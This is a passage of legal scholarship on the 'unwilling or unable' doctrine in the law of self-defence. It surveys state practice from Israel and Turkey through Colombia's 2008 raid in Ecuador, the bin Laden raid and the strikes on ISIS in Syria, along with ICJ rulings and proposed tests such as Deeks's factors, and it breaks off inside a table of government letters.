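Israel's later statements were not entirely consistent. In 1979, according to the UN yearbook's summary, it warned that states unwilling or unable to stop terrorists "should be prepared for reprisals". The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, however, forbids armed reprisals. In July 1981 Israel returned to self-defence, telling the Council that a state attacked from the territory of such a state may take "all necessary measures in its own defense". The Council called for a ceasefire four days later. In a later debate recorded by the UN, one delegate described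 the bombardment of Beirut, the destruction of bridges and the shelling of refugee camps.

Brunnée and Toope report that the Council denounced Israel's early operations and that many states rejected them, but for various reasons unrelated to whether the attacks on Israel came from a state. The reactions therefore count against the lawfulness of these particular operations, but do not show a settled view for or against the unwilling-or-unable test.

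The reaction to Israel's raid on Tunis was much sharper. In 1985 members of the PLO unit Force 17 murdered three Israelis on a yacht off Cyprus, and Israeli aircraft bombed the PLO's headquarters in Tunisia. In Resolution 573 the Council vigorously condemned an "act of armed aggression perpetrated by Israel against Tunisian territory". This wording counts against the argument that a strike on a group is not a use of force against the state where the group is based. But Williams (2013), in *Piercing the Shield of Sovereignty*, notes that the controversy over the raid centres on whether the murders amounted to an armed attack, and thinks it clearly unlikely that they did when viewed in isolation. If they did not, Israel's case failed the doctrine's first condition, and nobody needed to decide whether Tunisia was unwilling or unable to act.

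In the 1990s Turkey and Iran both struck Kurdish groups in northern Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government had lost control after the 1991 Gulf War. Turkey, which was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), wrote to the UN in 1996 that Iraq had a duty not to let anyone stage terrorist acts from its territory, and that a country must inevitably resort to "necessary and appropriate force" if its neighbour is unwilling or unable to prevent such attacks. In January 1997 it cited Iraq's "inability to exercise its authority" over the north. This was an almost pure case of inability, because Iraq was not helping the PKK and could not have sent its army into the area without defying the Western powers that were protecting the Kurds. The evidence that Iran relied on the same standard is weaker, since Brunnée and Toope note only that another scholar, Kinga Tibori-Szabó, suggests it did. Iraq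 protested against the incursions, but the Security Council took no action, perhaps more because Iraq was isolated than because of any view of the law.

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and the United States responded with cruise missile strikes on a factory in Sudan and training camps in Afghanistan. Deeks cites the American letter to the Security Council as an example of the unwilling-or-unable test. In it, the United States said it had repeatedly tried to persuade Sudan and the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, to shut down terrorist activities and stop cooperating with Osama bin Laden's organisation. The attempts at persuasion fit the idea of an unwilling state, but the allegation of cooperation goes further and would also fit an older argument that the two governments had taken part. According to Brunnée and Toope, the United States relied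 mainly on broad tests of state involvement in the 1980s and moved towards the unwilling-or-unable standard in the 1990s. The 1998 letter seems to combine the two approaches. Several allies supported the strikes, while Russia and many Arab governments criticised them.

Russia made a similar claim about Georgia in 2002. Chechen fighters were sheltering in the Pankisi Gorge, a mountainous area near the Russian border that Georgia did not effectively control. Deeks reports that Russia used force there after concluding that Georgia was unwilling or unable to suppress the fighters' attacks, and that the United States publicly criticised the bombing. She presumes that the United States disagreed with how Russia had applied the test, since it used the test itself. That is plausible, but a government criticising a rival for bombing a friendly country may not have considered which legal standard it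 was applying.

Deeks takes these episodes as evidence that "many states" regard the test as correct. They show that several militarily capable states found the test useful when they wanted to use force themselves. They are much weaker evidence of the views of the states whose territory was bombed, or of the governments that kept quiet.

### After 11 September: the group as attacker and the state as host

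On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. The next day the Security Council adopted Resolution 1368, which recognised the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence. Resolution 1373, of 28 September, reaffirmed that right and ordered all states to stop the financing of terrorism and deny safe haven to those who commit it. This turned a general duty of due diligence into specific and binding obligations.

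Many lawyers concluded that the Council had accepted that an armed group can commit an armed attack, but the wording of the two resolutions is more cautious. Williams points out that both mention self-defence only in their preambles and refer to a threat to international peace and security rather than an "armed attack". Neither authorises force or names a country in which the United States might use it. But Williams also cites the legal scholar Christine Gray, who observes that the Council seldom mentions self-defence in its resolutions, so even a reference in a preamble is significant.

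The conduct of America's allies is better evidence. The members of NATO invoked Article 5 of their treaty, which treats an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and Australia invoked a similar provision of its security treaty with the United States. These governments were prepared to call what al-Qaeda had done an armed attack. It is less clear whether they meant that an armed attack needed no state behind it, since by early October the United States was blaming the Taliban as well.

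The United States and Britain began military operations in Afghanistan on 7 October. In their letters to the Council, both stressed the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda, and neither claimed that Afghanistan was unwilling or unable to act. The United States argued in its letter that the attacks had been possible because the Taliban let al-Qaeda use Afghan territory as a base, and that the Taliban had refused to change this policy. On the evening of the attacks, President George W. Bush had said more bluntly that the United States would make no distinction between the terrorists and "those who harbor them".

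This harbouring claim would allow force against more targets than the unwilling-or-unable doctrine. Under the doctrine, the victim state may strike the group, but not the territorial state's own forces unless they interfere. If harbouring makes a state responsible for the group's attacks, its army and even its government become legitimate targets in self-defence. In Afghanistan the coalition fought the Taliban as well as al-Qaeda and drove the Taliban from power within about two months, which the doctrine alone could not easily have justified.

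The claim is also difficult to reconcile with the Nicaragua judgment. A state that shelters a group usually does less for it than a state that arms and supplies it, and the judges had said that even arms and supplies were not enough. Lawyers have explained the war in three ways:

- **The law on state involvement changed.** After 2001, a state that knowingly gives a group a base, and refuses to withdraw it, is answerable for the group's attacks. Brunnée and Toope see the two letters as in effect an appeal to "substantial involvement", read more generously than the judges had read it in 1986.
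- **State involvement was never necessary.** Al-Qaeda itself committed the armed attack. The Taliban's refusal to act matters only because it shows that the United States had no peaceful alternative to force.
- **The case was exceptional.** The scale of the attacks and the sympathy for the United States led governments to accept a war that they would not have accepted otherwise. Williams mentions a debate about whether the episode created "instant" custom, which is a lot to ask of a few weeks of shock.

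Governments generally supported the operation without saying which of these explanations they accepted. Brunnée and Toope therefore regard the practice as ambiguous, which seems right. The war is reasonably good evidence that states no longer insisted on the kind of involvement that the Nicaragua judgment requires. It is weak evidence for the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, which neither government invoked, and it offers almost no evidence about a state that is willing but unable, because nobody thought the Taliban were trying to get rid of al-Qaeda.

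### The Wall opinion and the question the Court left open

The Court had its first chance to respond in 2004, when the General Assembly asked it about the legal consequences of the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel had defended the barrier as a measure against suicide bombers, and had cited Article 51 and the two resolutions of 2001. The judges dealt with this argument in a single paragraph, number 139 of their advisory opinion, in three steps:

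1. Article 51 recognises self-defence in the case of an armed attack "by one State against another State".
2. Israel did not claim that the attacks on it were imputable to a foreign state.
3. Israel itself controlled the occupied territory, and the threat came from inside that territory. The situation was therefore different from the one that the Security Council had in mind in 2001, and Israel could not rely on the resolutions.

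They concluded that Article 51 was not relevant.

The first two steps appear to set a flat rule that only states can commit armed attacks. But if that were the rule, the third step would be unnecessary, since it would not matter where the bombers came from. The third step makes sense only if the 2001 resolutions might have helped a state attacked from abroad. Both sides in the later debate can therefore cite the paragraph, and the judges gave no reasons for the first step that would settle the matter.

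The Dutch judge Pieter Kooijmans wrote a separate opinion, which Williams quotes as calling the state-based view the "generally accepted interpretation for more than 50 years". Kooijmans thought that the Council's 2001 resolutions had introduced something new by recognising self-defence without mentioning an attack by a state, and he regretted that his colleagues had not addressed this. He still agreed that Israel could not rely on Article 51, because the attacks came from territory it controlled.

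The following year the Court decided *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, which involved attacks by an armed group from another state's territory, the facts that the Wall opinion had lacked. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Uganda, whose army had occupied a large part of the eastern Congo after 1998. Uganda claimed it was defending itself against Allied Democratic Forces rebels, who raided Uganda from Congolese territory that the government in Kinshasa barely controlled.

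In paragraph 146 of the judgment, the judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the raids, directly or indirectly. Neither the government nor anyone acting on its behalf had sent the rebels, within the meaning of Article 3(g). Even taken together, the raids were not attributable to the Congo. In paragraph 147 the judges concluded that Uganda had no right of self-defence *against the Congo*. They therefore saw no need to decide whether, and under what conditions, international law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. They added that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border hardly seemed necessary or proportionate to a series of cross-border raids.

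The unwilling-or-unable doctrine depends on this question, which the judges explicitly left open. Their reasoning still leans against the doctrine. Uganda was fighting on Congolese territory because of attacks that came from there, and the judges treated the lack of attribution as enough to defeat its claim. If a group's attack could justify force on the territory of a state that had no part in it, they would have had to look more closely at the raids themselves. Brunnée and Toope count the judgment, like the Wall opinion, as a reaffirmation of the narrow view. The more cautious reading is that the Court has applied only the narrow view but has avoided ruling out others.

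Another part of the judgment concerns states that are unable to act. Uganda had also argued that the Congo, then called Zaire, breached its duty of vigilance by tolerating the rebels in earlier years. The judges disagreed, because the rebels operated in remote and difficult mountains where neither government could stop them, and failing to act in such conditions was not the same as tolerating them. This supports Tsagourias's point that inability is not always wrongful.

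Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, the German judge, thought the majority should have addressed the open question here. Both considered it unreasonable to deny a state the right to defend itself merely because the attacker is not a state, and both had in mind places where a government has almost no authority. In their view, if irregulars carry out an attack that would be an armed attack had regular troops carried it out, Article 51 does not bar the victim state from defending itself. Its response must still be necessary and proportionate.

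Simma accepted that the restrictive interpretation might have prevailed for a long time. He argued that state practice and *opinio juris* had changed since 2001, that the two resolutions affirmed the change, and that the Court urgently needed to reconsider its position. Kooijmans also doubted the basis of the majority's position. As Wilmshurst notes, he questioned whether the Definition of Aggression as a whole was customary law, although the Court had accepted Article 3(g) as custom since 1986.

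Neither judge endorsed the unwilling-or-unable test by name. Their position is broader than the test in one way, since they did not say what a victim state must find out about the territorial state before it acts. It is also the opinion of only two judges, whom the majority declined to follow.

### Lebanon, 2006

On 12 July 2006, seven months after the Congo judgment, Hezbollah fighters crossed from Lebanon into Israel under cover of rocket fire, killed several soldiers and captured two. Hezbollah, an armed Shia movement and political party, controlled much of southern Lebanon. Israel responded with air strikes across Lebanon and later a ground invasion.

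Israel blamed the Lebanese government, from whose territory Hezbollah had attacked, as well as Iran and Syria. Two days later, Deeks records, Israel told the Security Council that Lebanon had relinquished control of the country to Hezbollah instead of exercising its full sovereignty. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a government that has lost control of a group is difficult to hold responsible for what the group does. Hezbollah had a minister in the Lebanese cabinet, which made it harder than usual to tell whether the government was unwilling or unable to act. The cabinet answered that it had not known about the raid and did not endorse it.

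The reactions were very different from those of 1978 and 1985. Most members of the Council who spoke accepted that Israel had a right to defend itself, as did the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. Many of them condemned the scale of the response, especially the bombing of Beirut's airport and of roads and bridges far from the border. A government that objects to disproportionate force usually assumes that some force would have been lawful. The debate is therefore some of the best evidence from this period that governments had come to accept self-defence after an attack by an armed group that no state had sent.

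It is weaker evidence for the unwilling-or-unable test. Few speakers explained whether Israel's right was against Hezbollah or against Lebanon, and the discussion did not focus on what Lebanon could realistically have done about a militia that many observers thought stronger than the Lebanese army. In August the Council adopted Resolution 1701, which called on Hezbollah to stop all attacks and on Israel to stop all offensive military operations. It also enlarged UNIFIL, the force it had created in 1978, to as many as 15,000 troops, and gave it the task of helping the Lebanese army take control of the south.

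## Turning the phrase into a test, 2005 to 2012

By the time Israel bombed Lebanon in 2006, several governments had justified strikes abroad by calling another state unwilling or unable to act, but none had explained how a government should find out whether that was true. Deeks found that scholars, too, usually recited the phrase without discussing it. A state with a tiny army and no control over large parts of its territory plainly cannot suppress a large, well-organised group. But the phrase does not settle whether a government is "unable" if it doubts that the group is on its soil, needs several days to act, or can arrest three-quarters of the fighters but believes it has no grounds to use force against the rest.

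She argues that the vagueness harms both sides. A victim state with other motives can use the claim as a pretext, because it is easy to make and hard to disprove. A more cautious victim state may put up with attacks it could lawfully stop, because it fears the political consequences. The territorial state does not know what it must do to avoid foreign strikes.

### The Chatham House Principles

*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) drew on a questionnaire that Chatham House, a London research institute, had sent to a small group of lawyers and scholars in Britain. The group included Michael Wood, then legal adviser to the Foreign Office, and Daniel Bethlehem, who succeeded him the following year. The text became known as the Chatham House Principles. Its sixth section deals with armed groups. Lawyers usually cite that section as Principle F, its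 label in the journal version, *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force* (2006).

Under Principle F, the right of self-defence extends to attacks by armed groups, on these conditions:

- The attack must be large-scale.
- It must be "evident" that the territorial state is unable or unwilling to deal with the group itself.
- Force from outside must be necessary, in circumstances where the victim state cannot obtain consent.
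- The victim state may use force against the territorial state's government only as far as it needs to in order to avert or end the attack.

Because the condition uses the word "evident", a mere suspicion that the neighbour will not act would not meet it. The commentary adds that a victim state must show that force would be effective against the attack and that no other means would be, a point about necessity that governments seldom mention. Wilmshurst observes that foreign armies do not easily root out terrorist organisations. If the attack is only imminent, the territorial state is entitled to deal with the group in its own way first, and outsiders may step in only in "the most compelling emergency".

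The commentary also covers cases where the territorial state has broken no rule. Self-defence is an inherent right, so the victim state need not prove that anyone else violated the law. A note in *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force* reconciles this with the Congo judgment of December 2005, which it interprets as ruling out self-defence against the territorial state but not necessarily against the armed group.

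The questionnaire asked whether a state may use force against terrorists in a country that is merely unable to stop them. Most of those who answered said yes, but several thought the case would rarely arise. Franklin Berman, a former Foreign Office legal adviser, reasoned that a willing government will act jointly with the victim state or let it act, and that one that refuses to do either counts as unwilling. Wood also expected that an unable state would often consent, and the international lawyer Malcolm Shaw thought such a state must seek help.

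This neat solution almost eliminates inability as a separate category. It also treats the refusal of foreign troops as a sign of bad faith, though a weak government may refuse them because it fears that a foreign army will bring it down or will not leave.

### Deeks's six factors

Principle F made "unable or unwilling" a condition but did not specify how a government should apply it. Deeks tried to do so in 2012. She looked at the facts that attacking governments had cited to justify themselves in the cases she had collected, such as the local army's weakness, its links with the group or the requests it had ignored. She presumed that these governments had chosen the facts most likely to persuade others, so she sorted the facts into categories and turned the categories into factors.

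She made little use of other states' reactions, even for recent cases, because Security Council debates are mostly political and speakers rarely identify which facts convinced them. She responds to the resulting bias toward states that use force by arguing that they would have to live with the test too. Turkey might like a lax version for its operations in Iraq, but Iran could apply the same version to Turkey if Kurdish rebels there were planning attacks on Iran. This is a good argument for middling powers, but a weaker one for states too powerful for others to risk attacking.

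A government may mention its earlier requests just to look patient, so her factors are best read as a proposal that fits much of the practice.

Some factors are procedural, meaning steps that the victim state must take. Others are substantive, meaning questions that it must answer on the facts.

1. *Seek consent or cooperation first.* The victim state should ask for permission to use force and, if the answer is no, explore a joint operation. Two governments will probably know more about the target than one, and their forces are less likely to clash by accident. A second government will also have examined the case for force. This factor is both procedural and substantive.

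2. *Consider the nature of the threat.* The victim state looks at how intense and sophisticated the attacks are, how many members of the group are in the area, how senior they are, and how soon they may strike again. If the group has killed hundreds of people and plans more attacks within a week, the victim state may reasonably demand more of the territorial state. This is a substantive question.

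3. *Ask the territorial state to act, and give it time.* It might arrest the group's members, expel them, hand them over or attack them. How long it should have depends on how soon the next attack may come. This factor is procedural, and it has an exception for cases in which asking would itself endanger the victim state, for instance because officials would warn the group. Deeks at one point also excuses requests that would be futile, but she ends with the narrower version. Even a government that has been helping the group may think again once it sees that force is coming.

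4. *Reasonably assess the territorial state's control and capacity.* The victim state asks whether the government holds the area in question, and whether its soldiers or police are equal to the job. An admission helps. When the United States attacked Vietnamese communist forces in Cambodia in 1970, it could point out that Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's former leader, had acknowledged that he could not remove them. Improvement counts as well. American instructors were already training Georgian troops for the Pankisi Gorge in 2002, which may be one reason why other states criticised Russia's bombing there. This is again a substantive question.

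5. *Reasonably assess the means that the territorial state proposes.* Suppose 1,000 rebels are attacking Macedonia from Bulgaria, and Bulgaria offers to send police to arrest them. Macedonia thinks that only an army could do it. It must judge the offer in good faith, remembering that no plan will catch every fighter, and if in doubt it should let Bulgaria try. If the plan fails, Macedonia may reconsider. This factor is both procedural and substantive, and Deeks found few examples of it in practice.

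6. *Weigh past dealings.* The victim state considers how the territorial state met earlier requests and whether earlier attacks came from its territory. A new government or a better army can make an old record misleading, and a fresh request is due even after several refusals. This factor is substantive.

*Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors* (Gill and Tibori-Szabó, 2019) cites an early example of the duty to ask from the first edition of Oppenheim's treatise (1905). In that example, a state that learns armed men are organising a raid from a neighbouring country must first appeal to that country's authorities. It may defend itself if the appeal fails, if no appeal is possible, or if delay would increase the danger.

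Deeks expects the victim state to complete every procedural step, but lets it decide how to weigh the substantive factors. The territorial state can influence the decision by acting against the group or by supplying information. Sometimes the Security Council could make the decision itself. It condemned Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, so a victim state that can wait weeks cannot assume that the Council would be too slow.

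### Colombia's raid on Ecuador, 2008

Deeks tested the factors on a Colombian raid in Ecuador about which an unusual amount is public. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a rebel army founded in the 1960s, had camps in the jungle of northern Ecuador. On 1 March 2008, eight Colombian aircraft in Colombian airspace launched precision-guided bombs at a camp less than two kilometres inside Ecuador. They killed the FARC's second-in-command, Raúl Reyes, and about twenty other people. Colombian soldiers then crossed the border to collect bodies, documents and computers. Nine hours later, President Álvaro Uribe telephoned his Ecuadorean counterpart, Rafael Correa, to tell him.

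Ecuador broke off relations and sent thousands of troops to the border. Colombia said at first that its helicopters had come under fire from the Ecuadorean side, and later that it had been in hot pursuit of rebels who fled across. Ecuador replied that Colombia had planned the raid. The difference matters because a state under fire has no time to ask for anyone's help. For the sake of the exercise, Deeks mostly assumes that the raid was planned.

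| Factor | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or cooperation | Colombia did not seek consent, although the two armies had carried out three joint missions against the FARC | Counts against Colombia |
| Nature of the threat | The FARC had about 10,000 members and carried out 349 attacks in 2007; Uribe counted some forty incursions from Ecuador in five years | A serious and continuing threat |
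| Request and time to respond | Colombia made no request; its defence minister said that it did not trust Ecuador | Excusable only if Colombia had good evidence of collusion |
| Control and capacity | Ecuador had 8,000 personnel on the border, but its troops needed six hours to reach the camp and had last patrolled the area a year earlier | Contradictory |
| Proposed means | Ecuador said afterwards that it would have captured and extradited Reyes; in 2004 it had arrested another FARC leader in Quito and handed him over | Cuts both ways |
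| Past dealings | Ecuador said it destroyed 47 FARC camps in 2007, but it does not appear to have captured any FARC members | Could destroy camps; had not shown that it could catch the people in them |

The central problem is that Colombia made no request to Ecuador. Files on the captured computers indicated that Ecuador's security minister had met Reyes a month earlier, and Colombia said they also recorded an offer to move Ecuadorean commanders who were hostile to the FARC. Ecuador and Venezuela accused Colombia of tampering with the files, but Interpol found that nobody had created, altered or deleted any user files after the seizure. Colombia obtained the computers by raiding the camp, however, so the files cannot have been its reason for keeping the raid secret. To rely on the exception, it needed evidence of collusion before the raid, and its minister's remark about trust does not show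 that it had any.

The last row of the table shows a deeper problem, which is that Ecuador's ability depended on the aim Colombia chose. If Colombia aimed to kill or capture Reyes, Deeks thinks it could reasonably have concluded that Ecuador had shown no capacity to do so. If it aimed to destroy the camp and seize the equipment, Ecuador had shown that it could do that. A victim state can nearly always make its neighbour "unable" by setting a more ambitious aim.

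Ecuador's record after the raid is also hard to interpret. It mounted more than a hundred battalion-sized operations along the border in 2008 and detained twenty FARC members. That may mean it could have done more all along, or that the raid frightened the government into finding the resources.

Deeks concludes that the case was a close call, although she also writes that Colombia had a good case for its actions. Applying the factors did not settle the question, but it showed that the answer would depend on what Colombia knew about Ecuador's links to the FARC before it attacked.

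Nobody argued in those terms at the time. On 5 March the Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body, adopted a resolution treating the raid as a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty. It recalled that a state's territory is inviolable and that no other state may use force against it "on any grounds whatsoever". A milder declaration by Latin American heads of state on 7 March denounced the incursion but also repeated their commitment to fight irregular armed groups. Neither text mentioned self-defence, and Uribe promised not to do such a thing again.

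Deeks calls the debate sterile and politicised, and complains that the OAS appeared to reject national self-defence altogether. The second complaint goes too far, because the words about inviolable territory come from the OAS charter, which permits force in self-defence in its next article. Her wider criticism is also partly circular, because she built the test from the claims of states that used force and then faulted the region's governments for ignoring it. They may have been legally careless, or they may not have accepted that a neighbour's weakness can justify bombing it.

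### The bin Laden raid, 2011

On 2 May 2011 American forces entered Pakistan by helicopter without its government's consent and killed the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad. Pakistan objected to the raid as an "unauthorized unilateral action". Barack Obama had announced the policy as a presidential candidate three years earlier, saying that the United States should strike al-Qaeda's leaders if it had the necessary intelligence and Pakistan was "unwilling or unable" to act.

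The United States neither asked Pakistan to arrest bin Laden nor told it about the raid beforehand. It had time to do so, since American intelligence had been watching the house for months. Officials said that a warning might have compromised the mission, and anonymous sources told reporters that Obama mistrusted Pakistan's intelligence service. If that mistrust had a solid basis, the exception to the third factor applies. In earlier dealings with Pakistan, according to press reports, the United States had repeatedly offered to stop its drone strikes if Pakistan acted against the targets itself.

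Colombia and the United States gave essentially the same reason for not asking, and neither published the evidence behind it at the time. The OAS took up Ecuador's complaint within days, whereas the Security Council welcomed the news that bin Laden could commit no more acts of terrorism and did not discuss Pakistan's sovereignty. His notoriety probably explains more of the difference in reaction than any legal distinction.

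Deeks infers that the United States judged Pakistan unwilling or unable, but Washington did not publicly explain how it reached that conclusion. She acknowledges that a detailed explanation would have meant accusing Pakistani officials of incompetence or worse, and suggests that states should release such information later. The delay suits diplomats, but it also means that outsiders are least able to check a victim state's strongest claim, that its neighbour would tip off the enemy.

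### The Bethlehem Principles

Bethlehem left the Foreign Office in 2011 and the next year published sixteen principles under his own name in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (Bethlehem 2012). He had discussed the subject for years with legal advisers from the foreign ministries, defence ministries and armed forces of several states. He thought academic debate was of little use to officials who had to decide whether to strike. In *Readings*, a post on the Lawfare site, Deeks (2013) called the article important and drew attention to the gap it described between scholarship and what states need.

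Principle 7 allows the victim state to direct force at people who are actively planning, threatening or carrying out armed attacks. It also allows force against people whose material support is essential to the attacks, provided the victim state has a "strong, reasonable, and objective basis" for treating them as direct participants.

Under Principle 10, a state normally needs the territorial state's consent and must make every reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain it. Principles 11 and 12 set out when consent is not required, and treat unwilling and unable states differently.

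| | Unwilling state (Principle 11) | Unable state (Principle 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Bethlehem's name for it | "Colluding" if it works with the group, "harboring" if it is otherwise unwilling to restrain it | "Reluctant host" |
| What the victim state must have | A reasonable and objective basis for concluding that the state is unwilling | A reasonable and objective basis for concluding that the state is unable |
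| Other means of stopping the attack | None that is effective and reasonably available | None that is effective and reasonably available |
| Duty to ask for consent | None | Yes, unless there is a strong basis for concluding that asking would seriously undermine the defence or increase the danger |
| Force against the state itself | May be relevant, depending on how far it helped the group | Not mentioned |

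A "reasonable and objective basis" means that the victim state can support its conclusion with a high degree of confidence, using credible information and all that is reasonably available. The word "strong" raises the standard further. Deeks said less about proof. She mentioned "clear and convincing evidence" as a possible standard and left the matter for others to settle.

The extra protection for unable states improves on the bare phrase, but a state can lose it quickly. When the victim state asks for consent, it must give the reluctant host a chance to agree to "a reasonable and effective plan of action" and to carry it out. If the host refuses or fails to do so, the victim state may treat this as evidence that the host is colluding or harbouring. Principle 11 then applies, and consent is no longer necessary. This is close to Berman's reasoning of 2005 and has the same weakness. A government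 may refuse a plan because it is a bad one, and the principles name only the victim state to judge whether it was.

Bethlehem's principles also apply earlier than the test Deeks worked with. She assumed that the group had already carried out an armed attack, whereas Bethlehem includes imminent attacks. Under Principle 8, an attack may count as imminent even if nobody has specific evidence of where it will happen or what form it will take. Combined with Principle 12, this could let a state use force before any attack, in a country that is not helping the group, without asking that country first. Each step requires evidence, but much of it would be secret intelligence.

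The *American Journal of International Law* published several replies in 2013. In *Dangerous Departures*, O'Connell (2013) thought the whole effort rested on a misconception, because international law already had sufficiently clear rules. This fairly answers the claim that officials have no law to guide them, but does less to answer the complaint that the International Court had twice been asked about armed groups and left the main question open.

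Michael Glennon, an American law professor, objected to the method. He thought that the principles replaced the practice of all states with the *opinio juris* of powerful ones, and that Bethlehem had mistaken a disagreement among governments for one among scholars. The objection is hard to answer. Bethlehem argues that confidential discussions within and between governments "carry particular weight" in forming custom, insofar as they have shaped what states do. But a state cannot protest against a legal view that it has never heard, and the states that took part in the discussions were ones with operational experience of these matters. Bethlehem insists that a legal principle must not serve only a small group of states, and names Colombia, Kenya and Turkey among those that have faced similar decisions, but he lists all three as victims of attacks, not as territorial states.

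Wilmshurst and Wood compared Bethlehem's principles with the Chatham House Principles, which they acknowledged also had critics. The comparison is awkward for Bethlehem because he had taken part in the Chatham House project. Its Principle F requires a large-scale attack, but his principles set no such threshold, and under his Principle 4 a series of attacks may count together as one armed attack. He had already told Chatham House in 2005 that any use of armed force should qualify, and that necessity and proportionality should limit the response.

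Bethlehem (2013) replied in *Principles of Self-Defense*. He disagreed with much of the criticism but welcomed the public debate, which he had published the principles to provoke.

### Are the words still undefined, and does each state judge for itself?

By the end of 2012, lawyers discussing the phrase had proposed lists of relevant facts, a duty to ask, and a standard of proof, but no threshold. A government could honestly apply all six of Deeks's factors and still not know how much control, or how many arrests, would make its neighbour "able". Deeks anticipates the objection that her factors leave the victim state too much discretion. She replies that no single fact will usually settle the question, and that a structured inquiry is better than an unstructured one.

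That defence is reasonable but incomplete. "Armed attack" and "proportionality" are also imprecise, and lawyers still use them. But courts and governments have argued for decades about how those terms apply to particular facts, and by 2012 hardly anyone had done the same for "unable". Gill and Tibori-Szabó later took a different approach, based mainly on necessity. They ask separately what makes self-defence *necessary* in an unable state and in an unwilling one.

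One of the 2012 proposals advises letting the territorial state try when it is unclear whether its plan will succeed, which would limit discretion considerably. But this advice applies only if that state has offered a plan, and a state that has not been asked will not have offered one. Colombia and the United States both skipped the request, so they never had to let the territorial state try. How strictly other states police the secrecy exception therefore matters more than how precisely lawyers define "unable".

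A government applying the test judges its own case at first, as critics charge, but so does a government attacked by another state, and neither may decide as it likes. The International Court held in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no "measure of discretion". *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force* adds, however, that a government can only assess in good faith the facts it has at the time.

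But a later judgment seldom comes. The International Court can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and a permanent member can veto any Security Council resolution that condemns it or an ally. Wilmshurst recommends that states publish as much of their evidence as they reasonably can. Deeks mentions a proposal by the scholars Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane for impartial bodies to check afterwards whether a state that struck first had been right about the facts. Such a body could have asked Colombia what it knew about Ecuador's officials on 29 February 2008, the day before the raid.

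## The campaign against ISIS in Syria, 2014 to 2026

Deeks and Bethlehem wrote for cases such as a rebel camp just across a border, but in 2014 governments had to apply the phrase "unwilling or unable" to an armed group that ruled cities in two countries. ISIS, which official documents also call ISIL or Da'esh, had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq and used the Syrian civil war to take over much of eastern Syria. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and declared a caliphate on both sides of the Iraqi-Syrian border.

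American aircraft began striking ISIS in Iraq on 8 August. Iraq had consented, so the United States needed no other legal ground. Justifying strikes in Syria was harder, because the United States regarded President Bashar al-Assad as an adversary and was supporting some of the rebels who wanted to overthrow him.

Assad's government raised the question of consent before anyone had bombed ISIS in Syria. DW's *Syria offers help against 'IS'* (2014) reports that on 25 August the foreign minister, Walid al-Moualem, said Syria would work with Western countries against the group and welcome help from Britain and the United States. He added that they would have to coordinate any air strikes with Damascus in advance, and that Syria would treat strikes without its permission as aggression. On 11 September Russia also warned that strikes in Syria without a Security Council mandate would be aggression.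 The American secretary of state, John Kerry, replied that a country under invasion may invite others to help it, according to UNHCR's *Kerry says 10 Arab states to 'do their share' against IS militants*. His reply addressed strikes in Iraq, but Russia was objecting to strikes in Syria, which had invited nobody.

According to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2014), Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the Council on 20 September that ISIS had a safe haven outside Iraq, and asked the United States to strike the group. Two days later the United States extended its air campaign to Syria, together with Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and with support from Qatar. The United States told Syria about the strikes beforehand but did not ask for its consent. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, noted in remarks published by the United Nations that Syria had been informed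 but had not directly requested the strikes.

### The American letter

The United States set out its legal case in *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2014), signed by its ambassador, Samantha Power. The argument runs as follows:

1. ISIS is attacking Iraq from safe havens in Syria, where it trains, plans and raises money.
2. Iraq has asked the United States to lead strikes on ISIS in Syria.
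3. A state may defend itself inside another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory" by the attackers.
4. The Syrian regime "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself".
5. The United States has therefore begun necessary and proportionate military action in Syria to end the threat to Iraq.

The first two steps make this a claim of collective self-defence, with Iraq as the victim state. Corten (2016), in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test*, points out that Iraq never made this claim in its letters to the UN, which mentioned its "express consent" but not Article 51, self-defence or an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required the victim of an attack to ask its allies for help. Iraq did ask for help in ending attacks on it, so objecting to the missing terms is a little formalistic.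 A more serious difficulty is that Iraq could consent only to strikes in Iraq. The Americans described Iraq as requesting strikes "in Syria", whereas Norway, which relied on the same request two years later, did not mention where the strikes would take place.

The third step states the unwilling-or-unable doctrine as a general rule, and the fourth applies it to Syria in one sentence without evidence. The United States changed "or" to "and", claiming that Syria both could not and would not act. Under Bethlehem's principles, the charge of unwillingness would remove the duty to ask Syria for consent. Corten regards the American version as broader than the one the doctrine's academic supporters had proposed, because Deeks's first factor is to seek consent or cooperation, and the United States sought neither.

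Power also made a shorter claim about the Khorasan Group, the US government's name for a set of al-Qaeda members in Syria. She said the United States was defending itself and its allies against the group, but cited only "terrorist threats". She did not allege that the group had attacked anyone from Syria or that an attack was imminent. This claim therefore depends on a much wider view of when self-defence begins than the letter's claim about Iraq, which was already losing territory to ISIS.

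### The letters from other governments

By early 2016, according to Corten, fifteen states were taking part in the bombing of Syria. Those that wrote to the Security Council gave different reasons for acting there without the government's consent.

| Reason for acting in Syria | State and date of letter | Whose defence |
|---|---|---|
| Syria is unwilling or unable | United States, 23 September 2014 | Iraq's; its own and its allies' against the Khorasan Group |
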